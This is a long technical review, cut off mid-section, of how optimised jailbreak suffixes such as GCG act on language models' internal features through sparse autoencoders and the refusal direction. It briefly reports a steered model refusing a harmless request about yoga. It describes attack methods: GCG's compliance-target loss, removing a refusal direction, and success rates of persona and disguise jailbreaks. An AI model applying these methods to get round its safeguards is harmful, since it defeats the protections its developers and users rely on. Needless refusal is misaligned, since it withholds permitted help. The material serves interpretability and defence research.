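# How adversarial jailbreak inputs activate a language model's internal features

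## Features, sparse autoencoders and optimised jailbreak suffixes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are ordinary writing, such as a story or a role for the model to play. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model takes as input) found by automatic search and appended to a harmful request. It usually looks like gibberish, but a model that refuses the request alone may comply when the suffix is added. The best-known such search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

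Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every number the model computes while it processes such an input, but interpreting those numbers is hard. Researchers mostly interpret them by looking for features, which they obtain either by training a sparse autoencoder or by subtracting one average activation from another.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, keeps one long vector for each token and updates it at every layer. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values on a particular input are the model's activations. It begins as an embedding that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then adds two contributions: attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms what is already there. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer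 $l$, then, in the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, one layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

apart from details such as normalisation. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

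As the subscript $1{:}i$ indicates, attention at token $i$ draws only on tokens up to $i$, so a suffix cannot change the activations on the request before it. It can affect only the activations on its own tokens and on later ones, namely the template tokens (the fixed chat-format tokens between the user's message and the model's reply) and the reply.

A feature is a direction in this space of activations that represents some property of the input or of the coming output, such as its language, sentiment or topic. How far the activation extends along the direction indicates how strongly the property is present. The hypothesis that models represent concepts this way is widely held and has a good deal of experimental support. The directions do not line up with the individual coordinates of the activation vector, partly because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition),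 so researchers can learn little from single coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it separately, on activations they have collected from one layer of a finished model. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad h' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

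The encoder produces a vector $z$ that is much longer than $h$, and ReLU sets its negative entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation strength of one dictionary feature on that token, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant to get $h'$, an approximation of $h$.

Training pushes $h'$ towards $h$ while penalising the total size of $z$. This penalty makes $z$ sparse, so nearly all its entries are zero on any one token. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16 times the width of the activation as a typical number of entries for $z$. The number of features active on a token, called the L0, depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. For a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Saiyed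 and colleagues used five SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, and the L0 of these SAEs ranged from 11 to 310. Reporting that an attack activates 200 features is therefore uninformative without knowing how many the same SAE activates on ordinary text.

The approximation $h'$ never matches the activation $h$ exactly, and the difference, $e = h - h'$, is the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) edit $z$ to alter a model's behaviour, then add $e$ back so that the model keeps the information the SAE dropped. An attack might act partly through $e$, and the dictionary features would not show that part of its effect.

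Training does not label dictionary features. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person or another language model then writes a short description, which might be "toxic substances" if the top passages all concern poisons. Because the label summarises the feature's strongest activations on ordinary text, it is only a reasonable guess about what the feature does on a string of gibberish.

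### Concept vectors and the refusal direction

Researchers train an SAE to find features in a model's activations, then work out what each feature means. To build a concept vector, they choose the concept first. They pick two sets of texts that contrast on that concept, average the activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Arditi and colleagues applied this to refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed, at each layer $l$ and each template token $i$,

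$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean on the harmless ones. This yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They tried all the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and best caused refusal when they added it, with little change to the model's other behaviour. That vector is the refusal direction. Removing it means subtracting from every activation its component along the direction, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, with $\hat{r}$ the vector scaled to length one.

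In 13 open chat models of that period, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding or subtracting a direction is called steering. It provides evidence that a concept vector affects what the model does, which a label based on top passages does not provide.

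A concept vector has the weakness that it captures every difference between the two sets. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in subject matter and in the refusal they provoke, so a single subtraction may mix features that respond to dangerous content (harm features) with features that directly cause the model to refuse (refusal features). An SAE can in principle separate them.

### What GCG optimises

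GCG does not look for a suffix that makes a model produce some particular harmful text. It aims at the beginning of the reply. Let $x$ be the whole input, suffix included, and let $y^*$ be an agreeing opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$$

which is the same as making that opening as probable as possible. Only the suffix may change. The search relies on the gradient of this loss, so it needs a model whose weights are available, although the resulting suffix sometimes works on other models too.

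The objective relies on a model continuing to comply once it has started to agree. Zou and colleagues included the restatement of the request because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" likely by changing the subject. Even with this kind of target opening, the approach can fail. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an attempt to find one universal suffix for each of three models. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 complied, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips, and their answers scored 0.05 and 0.03 for harmfulness on a scale that runs to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.28.

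The suffixes are gibberish because the loss has no term that rewards grammar or sense. The search favours any token that raises the probability of the opening, whether or not it fits the token before it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{102}$ different suffixes of twenty tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these are readable sentences, so a search that does not favour them will rarely find one.

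The loss doesn't constrain the model's internal activations either. A suffix that produces the target output counts as a success whether it weakens the refusal direction, strengthens features that normally accompany helpful answers, or pushes the activations somewhere that ordinary text never takes them.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Other jailbreaks work through their wording. In a persona prompt, the attacker asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Disguise templates hide the request inside another task, such as code completion, and in persuasion attacks a language model rewrites the request with a plausible justification. Assogba and colleagues group attacks into wrappers, which embed the original request in added text, and re-writers, which rephrase it. An optimised suffix is a wrapper because it leaves the request unchanged, but the text it adds has no evident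 meaning. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) shows a similar contrast in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves. For the same task, GCG surrounded the attacker's instruction with tokens to which a language model would assign very low probability, while an attack written by a language model was a coherent order presented as coming from an administrator.

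If a jailbreak written as a story activates features for fiction, the story form explains why, but features that activate on a string of unrelated fragments need some other explanation.

### How well suffixes work on recent models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an early open chat model. Their attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully) were up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Unmodified suffixes are much less effective against newer commercial models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested five GCG suffixes, at least some of them found on Vicuna and Llama 2, against later models, alongside attacks in ordinary language. They counted a request as answered if any permitted try succeeded, so each attack needs to be compared with the plain request at the same number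 of tries.

| Input | Tries per request | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 15 | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| "Developer mode" persona | 5 | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request | 5 | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Best disguise template | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Plain request | 36 | 26% | 8% | 6% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did no better than asking directly. An attack that combined a hand-written template with an optimised suffix reached 44% on the same model, but the comparison does not show how much of that was due to the suffix rather than the template.

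Suffixes succeed less often on models they weren't tuned on. Across six open models, Saiyed and colleagues measured a median success rate of 55% for suffixes tuned on the model under attack and 8.75% for suffixes tuned on another model. Suffixes also seem to succeed less often on larger models. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) used a faster method related to GCG and reports success rates of 58% on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 34% on the 4-billion version and 0% on the 12-billion version. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall, from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

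These success rates are less reliable than they look. Cakar and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which inflates the rate. On the smallest model Tan and colleagues tested, that method gave 93.3%, while a language model acting as judge gave 62.6%. Both groups also searched with limited computing power, so the success rates at or near zero may partly reflect a weak search. *Claudini* (2026) supports this possibility, reporting that AI agents raised success against the safety filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B from under 50% to 80% by redesigning the search algorithm. *SALSA* (2026), which draws suffixes from a learned distribution, reports 100% success on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also note in *Sockpuppetting* (2026) that figures in older papers can become unreliable because developers regularly release more capable and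 better-aligned models.

On the strongest proprietary models, Luo and Han saw success rates near zero in pilot runs, which they attribute to the models' extensive safety mechanisms. Attacks in ordinary language still often succeed on many other models. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that requests written as stories succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, with a low of 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Skilled human attackers do even better. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, that a team of specialists had broken every model it tried, although the time this took rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart.

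Research on internal features therefore concentrates on small open models, where the weights are available, someone has already trained SAEs, and suffixes at least sometimes work. Assogba and colleagues, for example, used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the original GCG succeeded on only 3 of 22 requests with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 11 of 22 with Qwen3-1.7B. An average over every suffix the search returns can consist mostly of failed attacks, whose activations may not resemble those of successful ones.

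### Three questions for the evidence

A jailbreak suffix might suppress the features that drive refusal, or it might leave them unchanged and activate others that outweigh them. These two mechanisms would have different effects on activation along the refusal direction and on the SAE's dictionary features.

The same change in a model's reply could come from a few features activating unusually strongly or from many activating slightly more than usual, and this could happen on every token of the suffix or on only one or two. L0, activation strengths and reconstruction error can help distinguish these cases if they have also been measured on ordinary text for comparison.

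Another question is whether ordinary text activates the same features. If a suffix works by activating features that a polite request or a change of topic would also activate, only its tokens are unusual, and the model's response to it is continuous with normal behaviour. If it depends on features, or combinations of features, that almost no natural sentence activates, labels drawn from natural sentences will describe them poorly.

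## What theory predicts about features under attack

Most theories of why such attacks work come from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would still classify it the same way, but the model gets it wrong. Attackers usually make one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most favours the wrong answer, while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. GCG also uses a gradient, but it must replace whole tokens, and its suffix doesn't have to be hard to notice.

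Three of the explanations researchers have proposed for adversarial attacks have clear consequences for what an SAE would show. An attack may reuse features that are useful on ordinary inputs. It may exploit accidental flaws unrelated to the data. Or it may exploit interference, the spurious signal a feature receives when overlapping features are active. The direct tests of these explanations used toy models and image classifiers, not jailbreak suffixes, so the predictions about suffixes below are extrapolations.

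### Reuse of predictive features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the class in ordinary data but can be reversed by tiny changes to the pixels. An attack adds a pattern that predicts the wrong class, and the classifier responds to it as it learned to.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image so that a classifier mistook it for the next class in the list, then labelled it with that class. A dog still looked like a dog but had the label "frog". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone. To a person every label was wrong, yet the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. In a replication reported in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs,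 Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), it got 23.7% or 33.2% of them right, depending on how the attack measured the size of the alterations, compared with 10% for guessing. The new classifier had never seen a frog labelled as a frog, so it must have learned something about frogs from the alterations to other images.

If a suffix works by reuse, its tokens would activate features that already affect compliance on ordinary text, such as features that accompany harmless requests. An SAE would show a few familiar features firing strongly. Their labels would still fit, and L0 and reconstruction error would stay close to their values on ordinary text. Steering with the same features on a harmful request without the suffix should also make the model comply.

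### Accidental flaws

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. The method adds a term to the attacker's loss:

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier under attack, $y_{targ}$ the wrong class, $y$ the true class, and the $f_i$ are ten other classifiers trained separately on the same task. Minimising the sum pushes $f$'s prediction towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten predictions on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the resulting images.

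| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Classifier trained on relabelled images gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Classifier trained on relabelled images gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate what they visibly showed with the shifted labels, so it labeled dogs as frogs. It learned almost nothing about the target class from the alterations.

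Such flaws can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule separates them even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when a standard network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training set, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which suggests that the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

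Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that adversarial examples would remain even after developers fixed the flaws, and Nakkiran's result does not contradict this. They also noted that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones a model could learn nothing from, which strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and predictive features.

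Both kinds of attack exist for images, but an ordinary search tends to find useful features, and Nakkiran had to add a term to avoid them. GCG has no such term, so by analogy its suffixes should also reuse features at least in part. The analogy isn't strong, because suffixes lose most of their success on models they weren't tuned on, which looks more like Nakkiran's attack than like PGD. But transfer is ambiguous evidence. A suffix may transfer because two models trained on similar data share an accidental flaw, and it may fail to transfer because models with different vocabularies split it into different tokens.

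If a suffix exploits an accidental flaw in the model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should reconstruct its activations poorly, because the SAE learned its dictionary from ordinary text, which would not trigger the flaw. The features that fire should be hard to label, or have labels with no sensible connection to compliance, and they should differ from model to model. A large reconstruction error alone would not show that the suffix exploits a flaw, because a string of random tokens is also unlike ordinary text but does not usually jailbreak the model.

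### Interference between overlapping features

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and must distinguish more than 128,000 tokens at its output alone, so many of its feature directions have to overlap. This overlap does little harm on ordinary text because few features are active at once.

To see how an attacker could exploit the overlap, write the activation as a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length one, with strengths $a_i$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the signal that the model reads along the direction of feature $j$ as

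$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The term $a_j$ is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference. Now let feature $j$ be a target that is absent from the input, so that $a_j = 0$. An attacker activates each other feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, and its direction overlaps the target's by $\epsilon_i = v_j^{\top} v_i$. The model then reads

$$\text{total} = \sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

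along the target direction, although nothing in the input corresponds to the target.

Suppose 400 features are each active at 0.05 and each overlaps the target by 0.05. Each term is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is negligible. But if all the terms have the same sign, they total 400 × 0.0025 = 1.0, the same as if the target feature were active at 1.0. If the signs are random, most terms cancel, and the total is typically about √400 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

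Models can learn to ignore random interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a negative bias before a ReLU sets small spurious signals to zero. With a bias of −0.2, a total signal of 0.05 becomes 0, while a total of 1.0 becomes 0.8. This protection depends on the interference terms cancelling, but an attacker can choose features whose overlaps with the target feature all have the same sign. To weaken a refusal feature, the attacker would choose features that overlap it negatively. Errors can also compound, because spurious activations at one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere with more features.

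The overlap of 0.05 is high for a large model, since random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. At that overlap, 400 features would contribute only 0.31, and reaching 1.0 would take about 1,280. Learned directions are not random, though, and an attacker can pick the ones that overlap most. A GCG search has much less control than the formula assumes, because it chooses only about twenty tokens, each of which activates a set of features together, and can't set hundreds of strengths individually.

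Gorton and Lewis use interference to explain why adversarial changes to images look like noise. In their account, the changes act through features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. A suffix of unrelated fragments would fit the same explanation, but GCG would produce gibberish even without interference, so the suffix's appearance isn't evidence for it.

In this case, an SAE that keeps weak activations would show a raised L0, with many features slightly active and no common theme. A sparser SAE may drop all 400 contributors and leave them in the reconstruction error. In the example, if the 400 directions are otherwise unrelated, the activation has a component of length 1.0 along the target and another of about 1.0 spread across other directions. The SAE's encoder might then detect the target direction much as the model does, and show one familiar feature firing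 strongly. Interference would look the same as reuse in the dictionary features alone. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to examine the reconstruction error and check whether the suffix contains anything that normally activates the target.

### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues first proposed the mechanism in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they found that small networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. This was only a correlation, and a network that stores more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap.

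There are two other objections to this evidence. The first is that Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of features per dimension from the size of the weights, which in many networks can be scaled up without changing the model's answers. Their toy model avoids this problem because it uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them changes the output. Their measure of each feature's share of the dimensions, which doesn't depend on scale, also broadly agreed with the estimate. The second objection is that dense packing should make deep, narrow networks easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size, but Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022. One possible reply is that networks with the same features and number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. However, a narrow layer has to hold more information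 per neuron than a wide one if it represents the same things. The result counts against interference only if the narrow networks did contain more superposition, which can't be determined from their shape alone.

Gorton and Lewis tested causation in both directions. Their networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

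Such a network learns to store more than 20 features when each is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance of a feature being active from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

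They then used adversarial training, which means training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary networks did for the same data. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained one. Attacks on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once, while the adversarially trained network had few active features on both clean and attacked inputs. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

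Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the input contains evidence for each of $k$ classes and the network must name the class with the most. All the evidence has to pass through a layer of $m$ dimensions, and with $m$ smaller than $k$ the class directions overlap. Because the right answer can be computed for any input, the researchers could exclude attacks that had truly changed it. They proved that the most efficient way to move the network from class $j$ to class $k$ is a perturbation

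$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attack therefore changes the evidence for uninvolved classes too, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$.

The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92 in networks of increasing size, against 0.00 for random directions. This is limited confirmation, because in a linear network the formula is also the gradient that PGD follows, so close agreement is nearly guaranteed. An attack that searches without gradients is a better test, and its similarity in the largest network was 0.55. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs reached 0.79 there.

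Their control experiments are better evidence. With $m = k$, where no overlap is necessary, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% at two classes per dimension to 11.1% at four. The researchers also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. The attacks didn't use this feature, though it was available, because it didn't overlap with the others. This answers the objection that more features merely give an attacker more to use.

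The same experiments help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Applying the same rotation to every feature direction in a network leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same best attack, even if their activations look different. The similarity of the arrangements depended on the data. When input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features were active together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the arrangements nearly matched and 98% transferred. Interference can therefore produce attacks that transfer well or badly, so transfer is a poor way to distinguish interference from reuse.

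### Tests on image models

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy. They trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. At the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these versions had less superposition, since they could think of no other change that would lower the error. But adversarial training may alter activations in other ways, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence from toy models.

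They also counted active features (L0) in 100,000 images per condition. At the last layer examined, L0 rose 2.8-fold, from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD. At earlier layers it rose by 12% to 39%. A weaker attack that takes a single gradient step barely changed the last layer, where L0 was 128. Interference predicts a large rise in L0 for an SAE that keeps weak activations, but L0 doesn't show whether the extra features were weak or whether they overlapped with the features that decided the class.

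Stevinson and colleagues studied overlap at the output of image classifiers, where the class directions are known. They inserted a narrow layer before the output and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual disturbance was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern when strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) compressed their activations into fewer dimensions.

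However, the classifiers were about equally easy to fool at every width. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Overlap between class directions influenced the form of an attack, but attacks succeeded almost as often when the overlap was small. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They measured only the final layer, so interference in earlier layers may still have contributed.

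For those earlier layers, they used existing SAEs for the image encoder of a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. The SAEs express the encoder's 768-dimensional activations in 49,152 dictionary features. They generated 10,000 pairs of an original image and a successfully attacked copy. An SAE trained on ordinary images might fail to represent the attack at all, so they first checked this by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model.

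| Input | Without SAE | SAE at layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, accuracy | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images, accuracy | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Discarding the reconstruction error undid the attack on at most 11% of the attacked images, so in this model the attack worked mostly through the dictionary features. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that an attack works through what the SAE discards. Interference is still possible, because many small contributions may already have added up along a direction in the dictionary before the SAE is applied to a layer. Saiyed and colleagues have inserted SAEs into language models under attack in a similar way.

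Stevinson and colleagues also compared which features were active on original, attacked and randomly noisy images, how many were active, and how strongly they activated. They present these comparisons as exploratory and draw no firm conclusion about which features carry an attack.

### Single neurons and the residual stream

If language models have little superposition, interference can't explain much about attacks on them. Several results from late 2026 raise that possibility. They concern the hidden units of the MLP layers, called neurons, which many researchers had considered too mixed to interpret individually. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. The most famous of them responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.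 Cammarata now interprets it as detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. The audits are preliminary, and the figures depend on the threshold chosen for weak activations. Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the sceptics quoted in the same news report, considers the essay little more than a hunch.

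Other groups have reached compatible results by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the Gospel writer and the other about a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

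These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but feature directions in the residual stream could still overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has much more to compress and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Every neuron in every layer writes to the same few thousand dimensions, so a neuron could have a single clear meaning and still write along a direction that overlaps with many others.

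Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give some evidence of this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They study interference weights, which are connections between interpretable components that exist only because the components share the low-dimensional residual stream, and which are useless or harmful to the model. They recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together, and some of these connections may be interference. An attack that activated such features together could cause these connections to affect the model's computation, although Turner and colleagues didn't test attacks.

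The importance of weak activations is also in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. This does not rule out attacks that work through interference, because the loss was averaged over ordinary text, where the effects of weak activations mostly cancel, and an attacker would choose inputs where they add up. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compared 23 open models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

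A more basic difficulty is that the interference sum assumes that features add. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found pairs of steering vectors that each steered a language model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produced four behaviours at four strengths. Because Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, they don't show that natural features usually do. But an adversarial suffix is also optimised, and it may push activations to strengths and combinations that ordinary text never reaches. A familiar feature firing at three times its usual strength might then have an effect that its label doesn't describe, which would complicate the reuse explanation as much as the interference one.

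## How activation under attack is measured, and what the measurements can miss

Whether an attack appears to reuse familiar features depends partly on how researchers measure activation. Results can differ between tokens in the same recording, and a change that looks large compared with a bare request may be small compared with a random string.

### Which tokens to read

A suffix cannot change the activations on the request before it, so averaging over the whole prompt dilutes any effect. In a prompt with 20 request tokens, 20 suffix tokens and 5 template tokens, a feature that changes by 4.0 on the template tokens and nowhere else changes by only 0.44 on average.

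Activations on the suffix tokens mostly reflect the tokens themselves, since any string of unrelated fragments would activate features for fragments. Activations on the template tokens reveal more about the coming reply, because the model has read the whole message by then but has not yet written anything. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that refusal features are most active on the template tokens. Leong et al. (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, report that many chat models rely heavily on these tokens for safety decisions. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, add causal evidence for GCG, whose attacks on Gemma-2-2B consistently failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix.

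Measuring activations a few tokens earlier or later can reverse the result. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last template token, for plainly worded harmful requests that the model had answered. At the end of the message, the activations were closer to those for refused harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. A researcher who measured only the last template token might therefore conclude that the model had not represented the request as harmful, even though the earlier position suggests that it had. An adversarial suffix complicates the comparison further because the last token of the user's message then belongs to the suffix.

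Studies that measure activations at different tokens can therefore report different results without contradicting each other. Saiyed and colleagues left special tokens out of their activation analysis, which probably removes most of the chat template's markers, while Yeo and colleagues measured refusal features on those markers. Yeo and colleagues did exclude the first token of the prompt, whose abnormally large activations would dominate an average.

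Some researchers take each feature's maximum over all tokens instead of choosing a position. This catches a feature that fires on a single suffix token, but a longer prompt gives every feature more chances to fire, so the control prompt must be equally long. When researchers measure features on the reply instead, a reply that begins with agreement will differ from one that begins with an apology simply because the texts are different.

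### What to compute

Researchers often compare two inputs by how many of their most active features they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten features that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The measure counts only whether a feature is in the top ten, not how strongly it fires. It also needs a baseline from ordinary text, because common types of SAE contain some features that fire on a large share of all tokens, often with no clear meaning. These features can appear in both sets whatever the inputs are.

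The mean shift of feature $i$ is its average strength under attack minus its average strength on a control:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{attack}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{control}}$$

A feature's average activation can shift by the same amount whether it rises slightly on every prompt or sharply on a few. Activation frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature is above zero, helps distinguish these cases.

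For features that an attack might silence, Yeo and colleagues use relative suppression,

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{control}}}$$

where $A$ is the activation of a chosen set of features. A value of 1 means the attack silenced them, 0 means no change, and a negative value means it strengthened them. The ratio is unstable when the features are barely active in the control, and it is undefined for features that only the attack activates.

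The average L0 over many tokens equals the sum of the features' activation frequencies, so it can stay constant while an entirely different set of features becomes active. In a TopK SAE, a common design, L0 can't change at all, because the SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features on every token and leaves the rest in the reconstruction error.

Researchers usually express that error as a fraction of variance unexplained:

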